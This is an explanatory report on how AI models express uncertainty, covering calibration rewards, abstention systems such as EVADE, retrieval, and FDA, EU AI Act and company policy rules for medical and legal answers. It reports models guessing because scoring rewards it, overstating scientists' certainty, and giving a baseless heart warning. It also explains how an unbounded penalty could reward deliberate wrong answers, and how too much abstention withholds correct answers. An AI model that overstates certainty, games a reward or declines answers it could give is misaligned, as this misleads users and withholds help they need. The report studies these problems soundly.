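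As a group, people ranked the phrases consistently, and the number they most often gave rose steadily with the strength of the phrase. But individuals can differ widely. Tao and colleagues note that one reader might reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% certainty and another 70%.

The researchers collected 50,000 ratings from paid online workers and kept only those within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave to each level of confidence. That left 12,762, about a quarter. If all the workers had rated like the careful ones, roughly two thirds would have remained. Carelessness explains some of the loss, since a few workers gave the top rating to sentences that declined to answer. But the final test set contains only sentences on which at least three of five raters roughly agreed, so the program's small errors on it understate how much real readers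 would disagree.

Whether such disagreement matters depends on the decision. NICE uses a threshold of 3% for urgent cancer referral, so a reader who takes "I believe" to mean a 30% chance of cancer and one who takes it to mean 70% should both refer the patient. If an action requires a probability above 50%, only the second reader should go ahead.

Models also have to interpret other people's hedges, for example when they summarise a scan report. Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested converted hedges into probabilities much as people do. But the models' numbers depended more than people's on whether the statement was true. In June 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists considered a conclusion "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but mentioned only a "possible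 link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism.

The passage records how sure the scientists were, and ChatGPT changed that in both headlines, including the weaker one, which many editors would welcome because the claim about vaccines is false. Similarly, a model that finds pneumonia plausible could change a radiologist's "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia" in a summary for the patient. Models showed a related confusion in KaBLE when they corrected a user's false belief although they only had to confirm that the user held it.

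Readers respond to these words. Belem and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by their co-author Mark Steyvers, in which people changed their estimate of whether a model was right when its answers expressed uncertainty. Tao and colleagues cite others in which people relied on an AI more or less depending on how confident it seemed, and in which reliable expressions of doubt improved their accuracy. The doubt has to be reliable, because readers gain nothing by adjusting their trust to wording that is unrelated to whether the model is right, as GPT-5's was on SimpleQA.

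Good wording also can't make up for poor communication between the user and the model. In a trial at the University of Oxford, members of the public did worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. A gap like that can arise because users leave out details the model needs, misread or ignore a correct answer, or both. A percentage can only help users interpret the answer, but a hedge that names a particular doubt can also prompt them to supply missing details. For example, a breathless woman who reads that a swollen calf would make a clot more likely can check her legs and write back.

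## How training, prompts and system design could separate the two

A model can often name a specific doubt when instructed to, but by default it tends to answer without mentioning any. One reason is that the tests developers use to compare models seldom give credit for expressing doubt.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviews ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance.

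OpenAI compared two of its models, both now old, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures per 100 questions, and the last three show the total score with a penalty of 0, 1 or 3 points per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
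| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than the other model, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even the model with fewer errors would have scored higher under either penalty by declining every question, but nobody had told it that errors would lose points.

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, a test can charge t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score for answering is then

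p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is 0 when p = t and positive only when p is higher. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is the earlier formula for the decision threshold in another form. If an error costs L points and holding back gives up the chance of 1 point, answering is worthwhile above L/(L + 1).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered too many. With penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero,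 which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were correct.

The same study shows how ordinary scoring discourages a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention a penalty, this reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who watched only the accuracy figure would have dropped it. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.)

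### Why judgement calls are harder to grade

An error penalty suits lookups, where a model that can't recall a fact should look it up, better than it suits judgement calls. If an X-ray indicates a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 40% chance of heart failure, a model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident would respond "I don't know", and the doctor wouldn't learn either probability.

Grading also requires a standard to judge answers against. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its definition of an error doesn't cover cases where the right answer depends on context outside the prompt, and it links these cases to data uncertainty. Its categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out degrees of uncertainty.

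Experts can supply a verdict when no other source does, but they disagree. The judges were split in every appeal that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. If a developer marks the majority's verdict as correct, the model learns to predict that verdict even when it is wrong. Recording how many experts chose each option, as script concordance tests do, at least keeps the disagreement in the training data.

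A later outcome is a better standard where one exists, but it may arrive too late or only for some cases. A biopsy can take weeks, and Sally Clark's conviction stood for years before a court overturned it. Doctors also investigate the patients they are already worried about, so a training set of confirmed diagnoses would contain few of the patients they sent home without a scan. In criminal cases, the later outcome is usually another verdict, which is also a judgement.

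### Rewarding an honest probability

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 if the answer matches a key and 0 if it doesn't, so it encourages guessing, as the tests do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this training worsens calibration. Isha Puri, one of its lead authors, told MIT News that models become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time".

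The paper's alternative is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward subtracts a Brier score from the mark for correctness:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose 60% of X-rays like the one above turn out to show pneumonia and 40% heart failure. The table shows the average reward for different replies.

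| Reply | Answer checking alone | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 100% sure | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia, 60% sure | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Heart failure, 40% sure | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Answer checking gives the first two replies the same reward, so it doesn't favor the honest one. With the Brier term, the highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², which the model gets by stating p as its confidence. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true confidence.

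The Brier score works here partly because it stays between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a penalty without a limit, such as the logarithm of the probability, could reward deliberate mistakes. A model that was 50% sure and said so would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic penalty. It could raise that to 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

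*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of question not used in training. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to score the model's answers afterwards. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

These methods need an answer key, but they can work even when the evidence in a question doesn't settle the answer. If a model were trained on enough X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, the reward would teach it to say 60% when the image supports 60%. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they trained models on how often each set of hospital findings led to the right diagnosis. RLCR also lets the user set the decision threshold, because the model always answers and states how sure it is.

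Where no outcome exists, a developer can have experts write criteria for a good answer and use the marks as the reward.

| Reward | What the developer needs | What a model can learn about an open case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | A right answer for each question | Which verdict is likeliest |
| Answer checking with a Brier term | A right answer, or an outcome that arrives later | Which verdict is likeliest, and how likely it is |
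| Expert criteria | Criteria for each case and someone to apply them | What to mention, ask and recommend |

Expert criteria can reward a model for asking when a swollen leg began, which neither of the other methods does directly. But they can't show that "60%" is the right number, and a model may learn to include the phrases that earn marks. Ratings from ordinary users carry a different risk. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people comparing answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, and training on their choices passes that preference to the model.

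### Teaching a model to hedge or be less specific

Training can also teach a model to express its uncertainty without using an answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and measured what share of the other answers were consistent with each one. They added a hedge to each answer based on that share, such as "possible" for 40 to 55% or "very likely" for 80 to 90%, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

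Three small open models were scored on how well their wording matched their consistency, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. They scored 0.52 or 0.53 at first and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. After training, with the hedges worked into the sentences, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the largest of the three. Some results sound odd. For example, the trained model may reply that it is "unlikely" that a certain man directed a film even though he is its best guess.

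This method matches a model's hedging to the consistency of its answers, not to the strength of the evidence. It could be applied to judgement calls without anyone knowing the answer, but a model that named the same Jack the Ripper suspect ten times would be trained to call his guilt certain. The study used only factual questions, where a consistent answer is more likely to be a known fact.

A model can also broaden its answer until it is likely to be correct. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, gives the example of asking for the largest city in the United States. If the sampled answers include New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, the method groups those closest in meaning and writes a claim that covers the group, such as "a coastal city". It uses questions with known answers to decide how broad claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy. With this method, a small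 model outperformed GPT-4o on factual accuracy by giving less specific answers.

For the X-ray, the broader claim might be "an infection or fluid in the lungs". That is more likely to be correct than "pneumonia" and still informative, but it hides the choice the doctor has to make, because the two causes need different treatment. A list of both causes with their probabilities would be more useful.

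### What a search settles and what it leaves open

When a model doesn't know a recorded fact, it can search for it. In a typical system, the model decides whether to search or answer directly. If it searches, it writes a query, and a separate program compares the query with a collection of documents and returns the closest passages. The program adds these to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer, ideally with a link to the passage it used.

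Searching helps a model with factual lookup because the answer is in a document somewhere. If the county archive is online, a search can find who chaired the council in 1931, and the user can check the name. This fails if the search misses the document or the model misreads it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

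For the woman with a swollen calf, a search can find how common clots are and how much each of her symptoms raises the probability. This reduces model uncertainty because the model can use published figures instead of its memory of them. But the result is still a 40% chance of a clot, and a search can't settle whether she has one because she hasn't had a scan.

A search can make a judgement call look settled. If someone asks who committed a crime, the search will probably return news reports that name the person charged. A model that has to answer from those reports will find a name, but it is not necessarily the name of the person who did it. Su and Cardie found a related effect, in which relevant passages made models even less likely to ask what an ambiguous question meant.

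### Training a model to depend on the evidence it receives

A model may also ignore the passages and answer from memory. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by replacing most names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stayed the same within a document but changed between documents. The model could learn how sentences and arguments work, but had little chance to connect facts to names. Numbers and dates stayed in, and the software that replaced names missed an estimated 13% of them.

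For each name-blind model, the researchers trained a standard one with the same design and amount of text. In the pair trained on the most text, the standard model answered 33.8% of a set of factual questions correctly without any supporting passages, while the name-blind model answered 3.7%. When the prompt included the relevant text, the name-blind model answered 45.6% correctly and the standard model 38.9%.

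The next table compares two models that could search Wikipedia and had to answer from the results or abstain. Each cell gives the standard model's result first, in percent.

| Test | Accuracy or F1 | Chose to search | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 38.2 → 44.9 | 41 → 56 | 21.5 → 13.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 55.8 → 61.7 | 38 → 49 | 18.7 → 11.4 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 80.6 → 84.8 | 34 → 47 | 14.9 → 8.6 |

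The name-blind model searched more often and gave fewer answers that the passages didn't support. In separate tests, its confidence also matched its accuracy better. The models were very small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them further on each task, so the results may not carry over to a large assistant.

The tests also had recorded answers. The approach might still help with one kind of judgement call, because a model that has never connected a famous defendant's name with the rumours about him would have to work from the case file, though it could misjudge the file. The benefit is less clear in medicine, since hiding the names of people and places doesn't stop a model from learning that a barking cough suggests croup, which a doctor would want it to know.

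### A system that treats the parts of a request differently

Developers can also combine these pieces around an existing model. Suppose someone asks, "Have they charged the brother, and did he do it?" A system designed to separate facts from verdicts could work as follows.

1. It splits the request and classifies each part. Whether prosecutors have charged him is a lookup, and whether he did it is a judgement call.
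2. It searches for the charge and gives the result with a source and a date. If it finds nothing, it reports that and doesn't fill the gap from memory.
3. It lists the evidence for each rival verdict. The brother's phone was at the house that night, but he lived there, so the phone would have been there whether or not he was guilty. A neighbour saw another man leave.
4. It states what is missing, such as the laboratory results and the brother's own account.
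5. It compares its confidence with the threshold for whatever the user wants to do. If it falls short, the system gives no verdict and names who can settle the matter, in this case a court.

The third step has the model give rival verdicts because a model that starts from "the brother" may collect only the evidence against him. Listing how each finding fits both explanations also makes it easier to notice a finding, like the phone, that hardly favours either.

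Someone has to choose the threshold in the last step. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital that installs a system for one task knows all three and can set its own threshold, but the developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't know what users will do with the answers.

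The first step is the least certain, because nobody has yet shown that a signal inside a model reliably marks judgement calls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests contain a judgement call, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other requests. It will miss 20 judgement calls and flag 40 lookups. If the judgement route also begins with a search, the flagged lookups will still be answered, but more slowly. A missed judgement call may get only a bare verdict, so it makes sense to send doubtful requests down the slower route.

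### EVADE and the decision to hand over a scan

Raiaan and Fahad (2026), in *EVADE*, tested the last part of such a design on medical images. Their system runs a vision-language model without retraining it and decides whether to give its answer or leave the case to a doctor. It calculates confidence as

c = λ × c_v + (1 − λ) × c_p

where c_v is the confidence the model states and c_p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its answer. The weight λ comes from a separate set of questions. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, c_p is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. With a stated confidence of 0.9 and λ = 0.5, c is 0.75.

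If c is above a high threshold, EVADE gives the answer at once. Otherwise, the model picks the region of the image that matters most for the question, and the software enlarges it and asks the question again. If the two answers agree and at least one has a confidence above a second threshold, EVADE gives the answer. If they disagree, the model answers again using both images together, and EVADE gives this third answer only if its confidence is above the second threshold.

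Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6, and the question is whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The model answers "yes" at 0.75 from the whole image and "no" at 0.70 from the enlarged part. With both in view it answers "no" at 0.50, so EVADE abstains.

Raiaan and Fahad tested this on three sets of medical image questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The other columns give results per 100 questions, calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of questions answered.

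| Test | Direct answers: right / wrong | EVADE: right / wrong / declined | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 74 / 26 | 70 / 27 / 3 | 0.241 → 0.184 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 71 / 29 | 57 / 28 / 15 | 0.393 → 0.282 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 64 / 36 | 49 / 22 / 30 | 0.317 → 0.173 |

The confidence scores improved on all three tests. Asking the model to check its own answer, by contrast, raised the calibration error to between 0.46 and 0.52. Raiaan and Fahad's statistical tests found no substantial change in accuracy, so they conclude that EVADE preserves it.

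The counts are less favourable. On SLAKE, EVADE gave about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only about 1 fewer wrong one. If a right answer scores one point and declining scores zero, a wrong answer would have to lose roughly twelve points before EVADE came out ahead, though that figure is very rough because EVADE avoided so few errors. On PathVQA, a wrong answer would only have to lose slightly more than one point. On VQA-RAD, EVADE gave fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones. It may have declined questions the model would have got right, replaced good first answers with worse ones, or both.

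Enlarging a region of the image did little to improve calibration. On SLAKE, the calibration error was 0.282 with the enlarged region, 0.290 with a second look at the whole image instead, and 0.275 with a randomly chosen region. Dropping the requirement that the answers agree raised it to 0.320. The model was better than chance at finding the relevant region, but Raiaan and Fahad conclude that it couldn't use what it found to correct its answers.

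If an X-ray fits two diseases, even a better model couldn't settle the case by enlarging the image. EVADE also discards useful information when it abstains, because the two conflicting answers are a short list of possible diagnoses. A system could show the doctor both answers, with the region that led to each.

### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Counting right answers can't show whether a referral is helpful. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest scoring a model's written answers from 1 to 5 in seven areas: factual accuracy, reasoning quality, diagnosis, the order and timing of events, uncertainty, safety and communication.

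The uncertainty scale separates a general disclaimer from a specific hedge. For example, it might apply to answers about a white patch on a chest X-ray that could be pneumonia or a tumour.

| Answer | Likely mark |
|---|---|
| "This is pneumonia." | 1 |
| "I can't be certain. Please consult a doctor." | 2 |
| "Without an earlier X-ray, I can't exclude a tumour." | 3 |
| "There is a patch in the right lung. Pneumonia is the more probable cause given the fever, but a tumour is possible. Repeat the X-ray after treatment to see if the patch has cleared." | 5 |

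EVADE's bare abstention would probably earn no more than a 2 here, even when abstaining was the right decision.

Another scale covers requests for missing information. Clinicians decide in advance which requests are essential to the case, and a model that misses one can't score above 2, however many other sensible questions it asks. The rubric also judges a list of diagnoses by the evidence available at the time, so a reasonable list doesn't lose marks just because the actual disease wasn't first. A serious safety error gets a separate flag that good marks elsewhere can't cancel.

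The three researchers haven't yet tested whether different raters would give the same marks or whether higher marks mean better care. They also point out that calibration has to be measured over many cases with known outcomes, not from a single answer. A developer would need the rubric to check whether a model explains its doubt, and a Brier score to check whether the amount of doubt is right.

### The cost of more caution

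Referring cases helps only if the model declines those it would probably get wrong and someone else can do better on them. On SLAKE, Raiaan and Fahad also tried the simplest policy, declining whenever the model's confidence was low. The model then answered 46% of the questions and got 60% of those right, compared with 71% of all the questions when it declined none. So it would have got about 80% of the declined questions right. If a radiologist would have got 85% of those right, referring 100 of them would have corrected about five answers on balance and taken up the radiologist's time on all 100.

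More referrals can also make each one less effective. A doctor who finds that four out of five referred cases were fine may start to skim them, and a patient who hears "see a doctor" after every question may stop listening. The amount of accuracy lost to caution varies with the method. The safety prompt that Handler and colleagues tested lowered most models' accuracy on intact exam questions by only about 1 point, while EVADE lost far more correct answers on two of its three tests.

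Requests that need both a lookup and a judgement are the hardest to route. If a nurse asks how much gentamicin to give a patient, a system that treats the request only as a lookup will give a correct standard dose that may harm the patient, while one that treats it only as a judgement call may withhold a number found in standard reference books. Splitting the request avoids both mistakes only if the system also accounts for the need to check the patient's kidney function before using the standard dose.

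## Where law and company rules draw the line

The nurse's gentamicin question is also hard to classify in law. Medical regulators usually have to approve a machine that diagnoses patients but not a reference book, and software can do the work of both. Regulators already distinguish supplying information from reaching conclusions about a patient or a suspect. But they wrote most of their rules for products with a stated purpose, and people use general chatbots for many different purposes.

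### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that help clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains the four conditions that a program must meet to qualify:

1. Its developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
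2. Its developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its developer intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to check the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

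Much depends on the form of the evidence. A potassium result in a patient's record is medical information, but a program that calculates the potassium level from a blood sample's electrical response is a device. A radiologist's report is also medical information, while the scan itself is an image.

The rule on recommendations comes closest to the distinction between lookups and judgement calls. In general, the FDA accepts a program that gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, but not one that gives a single diagnosis or tells her what to do. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives just that option, provided the program meets the other conditions. For example, a program may name a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are "highly improbable". So a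 program may give one answer if the evidence has nearly settled the question, and should otherwise give several.

A program that told the breathless woman's doctor "this is a clot" wouldn't qualify, because at 40% the alternatives are still quite probable. A list might not qualify either, because a possible clot in the lungs is an emergency. The FDA reasons that a professional who has to act at once probably won't have time to check a recommendation. It also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which grows under time pressure. For the same reason, it doesn't regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but does regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

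A doctor would often struggle to see the basis for a chatbot's verdict. The FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The program is still a device because the doctor can't see which information it used or what influenced the result most. A chatbot can give reasons for a verdict, but they are only more output. For a lookup, it can link to a source that the doctor can read.

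The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January to correct two references to time-critical decisions. It still listed that version as final in early September. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions are part of the statute. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the FDA clarified some points but kept many of its existing policies.

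### A drug interaction and an uploaded X-ray

The table applies the four conditions to three requests, treating each as something the developer designed the software to answer.

| Condition | A doctor asks whether two drugs interact | A patient asks whether to stop taking one of them | A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met | Not met |
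| Medical information | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recommendation to a professional | Met | Not met | Not met if the reply names one disease |
| Professional can check the basis | Met if the reply shows a reliable source | Not met | Doubtful |

The FDA lists drug interaction checkers for health professionals as an example of software that can avoid device regulation. It recommends that they link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the official database of drug labels. The same software becomes a device if it makes recommendations to patients or their carers, though under separate policies the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

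The X-ray request fails the rule on images, however cautious the reply is, because the software has to analyse a medical image. A phone photograph of a mole would fail too, since the FDA counts any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. If the doctor pasted in the radiologist's written report instead, the request would meet that rule.

This rule fits the evidence that models can confidently describe an image they never received, which makes their findings hard for a doctor to trust without looking at the image herself. The rule doesn't depend on how open the question is, since an X-ray of a badly broken arm may leave no doubt while a written history may fit five diseases.

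The word "intended" is the hardest of the conditions to apply to a general chatbot. The columnist Hiltzik, in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, notes that the FDA exempts products intended generally for patient education and not for diagnosis, which may cover chatbots that don't issue diagnoses. But a chatbot can explain what pneumonia is and then tell the user that she has it, and its developer can say it never intended the diagnosis. US regulators can treat advertising and public statements as evidence of what a company intends, so an invitation to upload X-rays, like Musk's, would make that defence harder.

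### Predicting crime and assessing evidence in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates systems largely according to their purpose. It bans a few uses and requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight for others that it classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act bans some systems that predict crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone must supply or use the system, the system must assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence, and it must do so solely from profiling or from the person's character traits. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of police who predict criminal behaviour from people's age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited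 AI practices (Part I)* contrasts such predictions with assessments based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The ban therefore resembles the objection to convicting one of the hundred prisoners on statistics alone. But a system can avoid the ban and still be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk law-enforcement uses, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, includes polygraphs, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and tools that assess the risk of offending without relying solely on profiling.

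| What the police ask | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Will this man commit a crime, judging by his age, address and marital status? | Banned |
| How likely is he to reoffend, given his past offences and his progress in treatment? | High-risk |
| How reliable is this witness's statement? | High-risk |
| Can you put the documents in this file in date order? | Probably exempt |

The last request would probably be exempt because the Act excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment, as long as they pose no significant risk. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can be classified as high-risk even if a person is involved.

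The exemption assumes that preparation can be separated from judgement, which is harder for summaries than for sorting because a summary may leave things out. The high-risk category can include questions with a definite answer, such as whether someone has altered CCTV footage. The European Commission lists software that detects this among its examples of police tools for checking evidence, and a wrong answer could help to convict somebody.

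The law-enforcement rules cover tools intended for the police or for others acting on their behalf, so they don't directly cover an X user who asks Grok who committed a murder, even if a million people read the answer. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply.

A general chatbot could still be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover systems that companies present as suitable for almost anything. If a company doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use such as police work in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's examples or marketing promoted it. The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind the courts.

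Most of these rules don't apply yet. The ban on predicting crime from profiles has applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for law enforcement and the other listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time. Some police tools may have even longer, because the European Commission gives August 2030 as the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities.

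### Legal information and legal advice

In the United States, anyone may publish the law, but advising a particular person on it generally requires a licence. Suppose a woman has lost a civil case in a US federal court and asks a chatbot three questions:

- How long does someone have to appeal? In most such cases the limit is 30 days from the judgment. This is legal information, and she can check it in the court's published rules.
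- Is it too late for me to appeal? The answer depends on when the court entered its judgment and whether either side filed a motion that restarted the clock. This is legal advice, because it applies the rule to her case.
- Should I appeal? This is also legal advice, and it requires an estimate of her chances and a decision about how much money and worry they are worth.

Only the last question is clearly a judgement call. The court file and the rules usually show whether she is too late, so in this report's terms that question is a lookup, or several lookups combined. It counts as advice because she may lose her right to appeal if the answer is wrong.

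Legal information can also involve judgement. Courts may disagree about whether a new kind of contract is enforceable, for example, but a general article on the question is still legal information. A chatbot that followed only the lawyers' distinction could therefore state a disputed view of the law as fact, as long as it didn't mention anyone's case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Developers also set their own limits through usage policies, which customers must accept to use the product. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective from 20 November 2026) with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

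| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and legal advice | Nobody may build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | A qualified person must review the advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told about the AI |
| Identifying people | No facial recognition databases without consent, and no real-time biometric identification in public spaces | No facial recognition to track people without consent, and no unmasking of anonymous people in order to harm them |
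| Suspects | Law-enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval, and nobody may predict crime solely from traits or profiling | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence |
| High-stakes decisions | No automation without human review | The human reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation |

Both companies can agree different terms with some government customers. They differ most on suspects. OpenAI will consider requests from police forces, while Anthropic's standard terms bar a detective from even asking Claude whom to arrest. Anthropic allows courts and police to use Claude for legal research and analysis, which again separates information from conclusions.

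Anthropic defines medical advice broadly, to include diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to decide how urgently they need care. The company has also changed which customers must have such advice reviewed. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, an earlier announcement, limited its extra requirements to outputs that consumers would see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rule applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation.

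These rules are easiest to apply to a clinic or law firm that passes a model's answer on to a client. They fit less well when a woman asks about her own swollen calf, because she is both the user and the person receiving the advice, and no professional is present. OpenAI's current wording addresses people who build or offer tools for others. An earlier version, from October 2025, more broadly barred using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that even under that version, users could ask for medical or legal advice and the model would answer as before.

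A usage policy mainly determines who is responsible. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers about legal advice to shift liability to users. Whether the model gives a bare verdict depends on its training and instructions, which a customer's contract doesn't change.

Requiring human review can also achieve less than it appears to. Hiltzik describes a lawsuit in which patients and relatives accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to override doctors and refuse to pay for care. The company replies that its clinicians make those decisions and that the algorithm only helps people plan for future care. The case was still pending when he wrote. Even if a person signs every decision, an outsider can't easily tell whether that person weighed the evidence or just approved the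 software's answer. It would help to know how often reviewers overrule the software, especially in cases where it was later shown to be wrong.

### Calling a verdict general information

An Anthropic spokesman told Hiltzik that Claude frames its answers as "general health information rather than medical advice". For example, he said, Claude can explain how a laboratory value compares with diagnostic thresholds while making clear that a formal diagnosis needs a professional.

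That description suits the example, because anyone can check that a woman's potassium of 5.8 is above the laboratory's upper limit of 5.0. It would not suit "You have kidney failure", which is a conclusion about her, whatever label comes with it. The label doesn't make kidney failure any less likely, and she still wouldn't know what else could raise her potassium. The label may change who is legally responsible if she acts on the answer, although under the European Commission's draft a label alone wouldn't take a product out of the high-risk category.

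The framing helps if it changes the content of the reply. A model that kept to general information would give the normal range, list common causes of a high result, such as a damaged blood sample, and explain which test would tell them apart. It would also have to tell her that a high potassium level can be dangerous and that she should call a doctor today. Telling her to call is advice about her case, so a model that kept strictly to general information would leave out the part she most needs.

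Chatbots don't always keep to such answers. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch. Its warning about his heart was so alarming that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, reviewed the data and called the warning baseless. Anthropic's chatbot also gave Fowler a health grade, which Topol considered dubious. A grade is a judgement even when the developer describes the product as informational, because it can't be looked up in a table of laboratory values. Fowler's experience is a single case and doesn't show how often such errors happen.

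### Stricter limits or wider access

Topol considers himself an optimist about AI in medicine, but he told Hiltzik that health care can't tolerate significant errors and that companies should test these products much more thoroughly before selling them to patients. He blames commercial competition for early releases, and fears that a few horror stories could turn the public against good tools along with bad ones. He advises patients to verify what a chatbot tells them.

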